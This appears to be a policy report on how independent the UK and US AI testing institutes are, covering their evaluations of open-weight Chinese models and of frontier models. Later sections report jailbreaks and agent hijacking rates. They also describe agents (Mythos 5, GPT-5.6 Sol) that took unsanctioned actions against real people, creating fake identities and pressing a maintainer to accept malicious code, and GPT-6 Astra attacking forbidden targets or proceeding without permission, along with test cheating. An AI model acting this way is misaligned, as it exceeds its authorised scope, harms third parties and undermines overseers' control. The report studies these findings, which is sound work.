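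A study of banking regulation points the other way. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for US bank regulators over 25 years to test two explanations for moves into banking. If regulators go easy on banks in return for jobs, fewer should move to banks when enforcement is strict. If strict and complicated rules make regulators' knowledge more valuable, more should move then.

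The paper measures strictness by counting severe formal actions, such as orders to stop a practice or the removal of a bank's deposit insurance. When and where enforcement was heavier, more people left the regulators for the private sector, and even more joined the regulators. This fits what the paper calls "regulatory schooling", in which regulators gain from mastering demanding rules and may even favour complicated ones for that reason. Another theory is that regulators are tough to show future employers their skill. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite a study of US securities regulators which found that law firms defending companies in enforcement cases hired the harsher prosecutors.

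Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve". They looked at totals across states and years, so they can't rule out that some individual regulators did favours for particular banks. Heavy enforcement is also only a rough proxy for complicated rules. They sampled only people who had posted a CV online, and those people may be more interested in changing jobs than their colleagues. The patent study is better at detecting favouritism because it follows individual decisions.

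| | Patent examiners | Bank regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | About 1 million decisions | About 34,000 careers |
| Main result | More patents for future employers | More departures when enforcement is strict |
| Explanation it supports | Leniency in exchange for job prospects | Job prospects reward knowledge of strict rules |
| Main weakness | One agency, whose staff mostly go to law firms | Does not follow individual decisions |

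Neither result transfers directly to AISI or CAISI. Examiners grant patents and bank regulators can punish banks, whereas the institutes only advise. Both studies also look at the jobs officials took next, while much of the worry about the institutes concerns the jobs staff held before. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that research on lobbyists, by contrast, finds that past relationships usually matter more than future jobs.

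Patent examiners can move to many law firms, but only a few companies build frontier models. Testers who wanted to please possible employers might therefore be lenient towards all of these companies, and comparing results between companies would not reveal the leniency. The regulatory schooling idea could also apply. Developers and private testing firms will pay for skill in elaborate evaluation methods, so a tester may prefer to develop such methods when simpler ones would do.

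Each institute has also tested far too few models for a study like the one on patents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 67% and 75.5%, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, researchers would need about 440 decisions of each kind.

### Evidence that would reveal a shared outlook

Cognitive capture, in which a tester absorbs the industry's outlook, would be hard to find even with enough data. In the patent model, θ represents leniency towards a future employer. A captured tester honestly believes that a mild finding is correct, so her bias is part of m. Even a study that isolated θ perfectly would count her bias as good judgment.

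An institute could get round this by running an experiment on its own staff. Testers would all rate how serious the findings are in the same records of model behaviour, half of which would show the developer's name. The institute would then compare the ratings of staff who came from the companies with those of staff who came from universities, the police or the security services, and check the ratings against problems that appeared after the models' release.

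| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Former laboratory staff are milder only when they can see that a model comes from their old employer | Loyalty |
| They are milder about every developer's models, and later problems show that they were wrong | Outlook shared with industry |
| They are milder about every developer's models, and later evidence supports them | Better knowledge |
| Both groups give similar ratings | Little difference between them, or an outlook that the whole institute shares |

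The experiment has weaknesses. Testers might recognise a model from its style, and a real but rare danger may not appear for years. The last result is also ambiguous, because staff without a laboratory background can pick up the same assumptions after a year or two at the institute. To check for that, AISI or CAISI could ask outside specialists, such as hospital infection experts or fraud investigators, to rate the same records.

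A shared outlook does not necessarily make testers lenient, either. People who leave a well-paid laboratory job for government may be more worried about AI than the colleagues who stay. Irving's first reason for joining AISI was that coordination is important and under-resourced, and his team at DeepMind worked on the safety of very advanced future systems. A team of such people might be strict about the dangers that laboratory safety teams study but pay less attention to others. The ratings experiment would not detect this, because it only covers findings that testers thought worth recording. A better check would be to ask people with no connection to the laboratories to list the risks within the institute's remit, then compare their list with what the institute tests.

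It would also help if either institute published simpler records showing how many of its testers came from each developer, whether any of them tested a former employer's model, and where staff went after leaving. The Civil Service Commission already publishes the names and job titles of AISI's most senior temporary staff, and could add a column for their previous employers.

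## Testing open-weight models without the developer's permission

AISI and CAISI don't need an agreement to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download one and run it. Since 2025, CAISI has published a series of evaluations of open-weight models from Chinese companies.

According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran GLM-5.2 on their own cloud servers. They did not use the service that Z.ai, the Beijing company that developed the model, sells to customers, so Z.ai could not watch the tests, limit them or substitute a different version. To check their setup, the staff reproduced Z.ai's published scores on one science test and one mathematics test.

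| | DeepSeek, September 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
| What CAISI measured | Ability, cost, security, censorship, adoption | Ability in five subjects, cost | Ability in four subjects, security, safeguards |
| Main US comparison models | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview |
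| Distance behind US models | Over 20% fewer tasks solved in the weakest subjects, roughly | About 8 months | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |

### The 2025 report on DeepSeek

CAISI used 19 benchmarks for its DeepSeek report of 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every one. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the US model solved over 20% more.

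In CAISI's security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models. Software agents built on that model were 12 times more likely than agents built on the US models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

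Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed American dominance. The scores CAISI published that December, when it tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, are less one-sided. They cover eight benchmarks and include gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on all but the two cyber benchmarks, and the American dominance in that table came from closed models.

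The harshest criticism came from Hartford, a developer of open models, who called the report a political hit piece in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He had a stake in the argument because he makes "uncensored" models himself. He wrongly claimed that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open model, when the test included gpt-oss. His complaint that CAISI should have tested early US models is also weak, since a business choosing a model in 2025 would gain little from knowing how easily people could jailbreak one from 2020.

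Two of his other objections are stronger. He pointed out that sending data to DeepSeek's app in China carries a risk that running the downloaded weights does not, and he accused NIST of blurring the two. NIST's summary does warn of national security risks without separating them, although a downloaded model can still be easy to hijack. He also objected that CAISI looked only for Chinese bias. In the December test, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when tested in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI put the same questions to GPT-5, but questions based on Chinese talking points can't detect an American slant.

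### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

The 2026 reports are more neutral and give more detail on method. On 1 May, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and that it performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro had matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI attributes the difference to DeepSeek choosing benchmarks on which its model did well, and says it committed to its own benchmarks before seeing the results.

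The cost results were less favorable to American companies. In 2025, CAISI found that one US model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. This time, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), although the administration had ordered the institute in June to stop publishing its model tests. The scores below are percentages from that assessment.

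| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on browser software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | No result | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting tools in a new programming language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
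| Expert science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |

The Chinese models nearly match the American ones on science and mathematics, where every model scores close to full marks. They fall well behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. The secrecy stops developers from training models on its questions, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test that shows one of the largest gaps. Hartford raised the same objection to the private benchmarks of 2025.

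CAISI described GLM-5.2's record on safeguards as mixed. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused 10 tasks that involved building a working attack without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. However, none of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

### How CAISI computes a lag in months

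CAISI borrows a method from exam research called item response theory, which estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of results. CAISI treats AI models as the students. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty, the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI uses the scores of 35 models to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and every extra 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten.

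V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. To express V4 Pro's lag in months, CAISI looks for the date when the best American models reached its level.

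The method gives each model a single ability score, so a model that is strong at mathematics and weak at hacking scores somewhere in between. The lag therefore depends on which subjects CAISI includes and how much weight it gives each one. CAISI weights them equally, which is reasonable but not the only option. It also estimated GLM-5.2's lag separately for cyber, and got about four months instead of six.

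### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

In July 2026, AISI published its own estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models, for cyber ability only. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro level with closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

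The calculation is simpler than CAISI's. AISI finds a closed model that performs about as well as the open one and counts the months between their release dates. It used two kinds of test:

- **Short tasks.** AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, from February, so it was four months behind. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.
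- **A simulated company network.** Each model had ten attempts at a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which makes the lag just under seven months.

V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than the headline range suggests. It performed below Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at cyber tasks, so V4-Pro's lag there must have been more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

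The claim that the gap is narrowing is plausible but hard to check. AISI has not published the 2025 tests behind the earlier range of 6 to 10 months, the new range is based on two models, and the two ranges overlap. The size of the gap is better supported, since both institutes found GLM-5.2's cyber ability comparable to Opus 4.6's. AISI also warned that the result can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

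AISI needs access to the closed models to estimate how far GLM-5.2 is behind them. Ordinary customer access may not be enough. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their filters switched off, and the public can't get those versions. With the filters on, the closed models would probably have scored lower, making the open models seem closer to the frontier than they were.

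Release dates can also understate how far an open-weight model lags. GLM-5.2 was four months behind what Anthropic sold, but if Anthropic had finished Opus 4.6 two months before releasing it, GLM-5.2 would be six months behind what Anthropic could do. Only the developers know how long they hold a finished model back.

### Whether the mandate biases the results

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and NIST describes the centre as a key part of its work to advance American leadership in AI. Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter in June that praised the DeepSeek research for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". American companies gain if customers avoid Chinese models, and CAISI depends on some of those companies for access. The government and these companies both have reasons to favour criticism of Chinese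 models, so a slant in that direction would not show whose influence had caused it.

The published numbers don't look invented. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheap and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking, and neither finding helps American sales. In September it estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was about four months behind US systems on cyber, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The independent research group Epoch AI estimated that the same model was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The benchmarks may explain the difference, but CAISI was not exaggerating the American lead.

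Bias is more likely to come from the choice of what to compare. Both institutes compared the cost of V4 Pro with the cost of similar American models. CAISI screened out US models that cost much more per token, the unit of text that companies charge for, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. AISI used Opus 4.5, which cost $12.50 for each cyber task that both models reliably solved, compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro. CAISI's readers would conclude that V4 Pro is often somewhat cheaper, and AISI's readers that it is about 45 times cheaper. Both comparisons are defensible, since CAISI used the American model that was the best value and AISI used one with similar cyber ability.

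In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI also switched the American models' filters off to measure ability and on to measure safety, while the Chinese models had no added filters in either case. CAISI had good reasons for both settings, but they showed the American models at their best both times. A company that runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers could add a filter, and CAISI didn't test GLM-5.2 with one.

CAISI's choices about what to publish may reveal more than its measurement methods do. It released DeepSeek's failure rates five days after a notice that left OpenAI to describe ChatGPT Agent's flaws. Security, fear of losing access and the mandate to help American firms could each explain the difference. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) describes a letter complaining that CAISI has also stopped publishing findings on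 censorship and propaganda in Chinese models.

### What the institutes gain and what stays out of reach

Z.ai and DeepSeek can't shorten a test, choose which version is tested or delay a report. They could respond to a harsh report by keeping their next model closed, but they would give up the wide adoption that open weights bring. In the earlier calculation of candour against access, a candid report therefore adds almost no risk of losing access.

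Other people can also check a testing institute's work on open-weight models. Anthropic, Epoch AI and the security firm Irregular all published their own results on GLM-5.3. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its results alone would deserve some suspicion, but anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests.

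Testing institutes can do less without a model's weights, as with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Because of how the model was hosted, the two institutes could run only a selection of cyber tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark. Kimi K3 scored 32% on that benchmark, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

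The American side of that comparison is harder to check. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted that the leading US models, which averaged 76.2%, were unnamed. The GLM-5.2 score had also changed from the 21.4% in CAISI's report six days earlier. Outsiders can rerun GLM-5.2 to find out why, but they can't do the same for unnamed closed models.

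Testing without permission also comes late. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, and CAISI finished its work on the model 22 days later. OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent for every user within a business day, but nobody can recall or repair downloaded copies of an open model. The institutes' findings can warn network defenders, and AISI presents the lag as their time to prepare.

That warning depends on knowing what closed models can already do, and the most capable models AISI has tested have consistently been closed. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, more than two and a half times GLM-5.2's score. Anthropic had given only selected users access to Mythos Preview, so CAISI needed the company's cooperation to test it.

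## The UK institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

AISI also needed Anthropic's cooperation to test Mythos Preview, and Anthropic gave it access before release. In April 2026 AISI published the results itself, which neither institute had done after the safeguard tests of 2025. Over the next six months, AISI reported that it could defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards, that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had targeted real people during a test, and that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

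### The 32-step network attack

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and presented it as unusually dangerous. At the same time, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the company launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger.

Most of AISI's cyber tests are short challenges that each test one skill. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A real attack on a company takes dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also built simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step, 20-hour attack that runs from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI also used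 it to compare open and closed models.

Mythos Preview had ten attempts at the attack, with up to 100 million tokens for each. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office computers there before it reached the controls.

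Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview, and AISI published its results in May.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as wide as three successes against six would appear by chance about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more convincing evidence that the newer version was better.

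AISI said it couldn't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because its test ranges have no defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms. That was more cautious than Anthropic's announcement. But a high score on a hacking test is weak evidence of AISI's independence, because Anthropic was already saying publicly that its model was dangerous. Findings about weak safeguards or bad behaviour are a better test of independence, since they hurt the developer.

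### How AISI measures the trend

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares the results with those of earlier models. AISI uses the time a human expert would need for each short challenge to work out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the newer trend by a wide margin.

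AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the challenges and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six challenges take eight hours or more. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per challenge, which makes models comparable over time but understates what they can do. METR, the independent testing organisation, gives some support with a separate estimate that the length of software tasks was doubling every 4.2 months.

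The bigger problem is that AISI's own tests are becoming too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest challenges every time, and its newer version completed both ranges. AISI says it is building harder ranges with active defences. Until those are ready, AISI will learn less about each new model from its own tests, however much access the developers give it.

### What AISI supplied and what the developers controlled

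AISI designed most of the tests and the developers controlled most of what it was testing.

| Part of the test | Who controlled it | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | AISI | It built both ranges |
| Human comparison | AISI | It timed experts or collected estimates |
| Testing software | AISI | It used its own platform, Inspect |
| Spending per attempt | AISI | Up to 100 million tokens on the ranges |
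| Model version | Developer | Anthropic supplied a stronger Mythos Preview after the first report |
| Date of access | Developer | AISI could start only when a model arrived |
| Filters | Developer's permission, AISI's choice | AISI switched off cyber filters for some tests |
| Requests in the GPT-5.5 safeguard test | OpenAI | AISI tried to get the model to answer them |

Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* adds that AISI built The Last Ones with the security firm SpecterOps. Help from a security firm doesn't make AISI more dependent on the developers.

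Inspect is the software that the AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to run tests. It handles the prompts, lets a model use tools, manages long exchanges and can have a second model grade the answers. AISI made it open source in April 2024 and published dozens of ready-made tests for it that November. A model's developer can't take Inspect away, and other researchers can check how it works or use it to run similar tests. But they can't repeat AISI's results on a closed model unless its developer gives them the same version with the same settings.

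The GPT-5.5 safeguard test shows how much those settings matter. AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. AISI published clear evidence that an earlier version was weak, but it could not establish whether the public got a better one.

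AISI's score for Mythos Preview changed between reports, which is another reason for caution. In its first GPT-5.5 report, AISI gave that model 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. About three weeks earlier, it had given Mythos Preview 73%. That change is larger than the gap between the two models.

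### The agents that left the test

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. AISI had been comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the staff found that in 10 of the runs AI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

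In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm, but it wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

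| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are weak evidence of how often each model would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

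AISI accepted much of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had not told the agents what they could do online, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, which made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. AISI notes that agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so its mistakes only partly explain what happened.

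The AI Security Institute (AISI) also had some warning. In April it had found that an agent inside one of its sealed test environments could identify the institute by name, and on 21 July it had reported cheating in all of its tests of cyber ability. In the incident report, AISI admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited that decision quickly enough as models improved.

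According to a passage of the technical report quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was targeting real people. If it treated the whole internet as part of the exercise, the incident would be closer to a dangerous mistake than to deliberate deception. AISI's own analysis was mixed.

The report is fairly good evidence of AISI's independence, because AISI published a count of the actions by model when it didn't have to. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) named both companies in its headline. The evidence is limited, though, because AISI could hardly have kept the incident secret. It had to tell GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and several affected people. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed incidents of their own that summer, so one more was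 less damaging.

OpenAI (2026) published its own account on the same day, 4 August. It stressed that the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use and attributed the other 17 actions to "another lab". It also promised to review how it handles requests for internet access and lowered safeguards. The review is reasonable after such an incident, but it could leave AISI with fewer of the settings it needs to measure what a model can do.

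AISI declined interview requests, and the UK government did not make its staff available, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI did plan an independent review by METR, and in August the two were still discussing its scope. In October AISI published updates on its security and on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI then built a test based on recent cases like this one. It gave a model a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Everything was simulated, with other language models producing the responses, so no real person or system could be harmed. AISI wanted to know whether the model would attack software providers outside the exercise.

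OpenAI let AISI run this test on GPT-6 Astra before releasing the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. When AISI changed the instructions to rule it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra asked for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

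The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own account on 28 September, reporting that Astra conducted this kind of attack more often than previous OpenAI models.

OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. In its launch announcement, the company claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and that Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket.

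| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test, launch announcement | 48% | 0% |
| AISI's test in the system card, internet access not mentioned | Not given | 12% |
| AISI's test in the system card, internet access ruled out | Not given | 0.4% |

Both sets of results could be right. Astra may have learned to avoid the kind of forbidden target that OpenAI tests for, but not other kinds. On 9 September OpenAI added a note to the system card acknowledging that an absence of failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. Tests that the developer did not design are useful because they can find failures that the developer's own tests miss.

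OpenAI could reasonably respond to AISI's finding by pointing out that clear instructions almost eliminated the behaviour, so a careful user might never see it. But a rate of 0.4% is not negligible when people run many agents. If runs were independent, that rate would produce at least one attack about 39% of the time in 122 runs, the size of AISI's July exercise.

The other reply is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that its surroundings are simulated, the test is much weaker evidence of danger. AISI accepted this and began follow-up experiments. It also noted that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting, so a model's stated belief that its environment is simulated offers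 limited reassurance.

### How OpenAI used the findings

OpenAI published AISI's results in some detail, including the fake identities that Astra created in the simulations and the runs in which it proceeded without permission. It also reported that AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without prompting. OpenAI could have left much of this out if it had wanted to hide bad news.

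The system card opens with seven points about the model's safety, including that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and better at staying within its authorised scope. None of the seven mentions AISI's result, which appears much further down. The section on AISI's test gives no figure for Sol, so a reader of the system card would not learn that Astra did worse on that test than earlier OpenAI models. Socket complained that the launch announcement left out the independent findings.

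The public learned how Astra compared with earlier models because AISI published that finding separately, 25 days later. In 2025, when the companies wrote the only detailed accounts, the public would have had no way to find out. The correction was still of limited use, because many customers had probably already decided whether to use Astra.

### Who approves the text

AISI has not made clear whether developers can read its reports or ask for changes before publication. Its accounts of Mythos Preview and the July incident do not mention any such arrangement, and neither does OpenAI's response to the incident. A developer might reasonably want to check a draft for trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. A right to delay a report or remove an embarrassing finding would be much more serious.

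The dates give some indication of how this worked in August. OpenAI says that AISI told it about the incident on 3 August, one day before both published. OpenAI evidently had AISI's findings in time to write a detailed response, but one day left little time to negotiate the wording. For Astra, OpenAI published AISI's results first, in a document that it controlled. AISI could easily settle the question by publishing the terms on which it shares drafts.

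### Signs of capture

There is little sign in the record that AISI softened its findings. It published the jailbreak of GPT-5.5, the count of actions by Mythos 5 and the comparison that OpenAI had left out of its system card. Its caveats about simulations and small numbers were sound, and they made Mythos Preview look less formidable than Anthropic had suggested. AISI could still have given ministers or the companies harsher findings in private than it published.

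One of AISI's main subjects in 2026 was models that misbehave without any malicious user, which are particularly embarrassing for developers because they can't blame misuse. AISI's coverage is still narrow, though. According to the system card, it tested Astra for only a small range of undesired behaviours.

AISI also used a developer's framing in the GPT-5.5 safeguard test. OpenAI chose the requests, just as it had set the definition of biological misuse in 2025. In the tests of ability and behaviour, however, AISI wrote the tasks and decided what counted as success. This is probably the main reason its result for Astra could contradict OpenAI's. Repeating OpenAI's test would presumably have given a result close to OpenAI's.

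After the August report, OpenAI gave AISI its next major model before release, let it run a test inspired by the incident and published the unflattering results. That is the strongest evidence so far that an institute without legal powers can criticise a developer and keep its access. Anthropic, whose model was responsible for most of the actions, declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release in September, though the timing doesn't establish that the report was the reason. AISI kept publishing about Anthropic's part in the incident, including an October study of Mythos 5 that named the model.

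## The US centre's testing agreements and the halt to its public reports

In the spring of 2026, while AISI was publishing its results on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, CAISI gained access to models from more American developers than ever before. Five weeks after CAISI announced this, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told the centre to take down the announcement and stop publishing its assessments.

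### The May agreements

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Trump's AI Action Plan and instructions from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. A spokesperson said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

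| | 2024 memoranda | 2026 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic | The same two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Timing of tests | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Version of the model | Not specified | Often one with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Supported |
| AISI's part | Helps suggest safety improvements | Not mentioned |
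| Minimum testing time | None stated | None stated |

The new terms could correct two weaknesses of the 2024 tests. Testers can measure what a model knows by using versions with reduced safeguards, and they can use secret information about weapons when they work in a classified setting. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they advise CAISI through the TRAINS Taskforce. But NIST said only that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced safeguards, without naming those developers.

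NIST also said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not list the evaluations, and the figure seems to include tests done after release. CAISI's main published reports up to then covered seven models, two American ones that it tested with AISI in 2024 and five Chinese ones. The public had therefore seen only a small part of CAISI's work even before the halt.

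Lutnick had made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government for testing commercial AI. That role is hard to combine with judging the same companies' models, because a contact point needs to stay on good terms with companies that an examiner sometimes has to upset.

White House officials told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story reprinted in Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department took the page down in May without explanation. A bulletin that NIST emailed to subscribers preserves the announcement's opening. Nothing suggests that the removal cancelled the agreements, but it made them harder for outsiders to find.

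### The June executive order

Mythos Preview had already made the White House rethink its opposition to AI safety measures. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, held two meetings with companies and trade groups about the risks. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before governments used them.

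Trump signed a different plan on 2 June, published as Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, according to the text in White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through the head of NIST.
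2. The same agencies decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
4. The NSA's director decides when to share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers.

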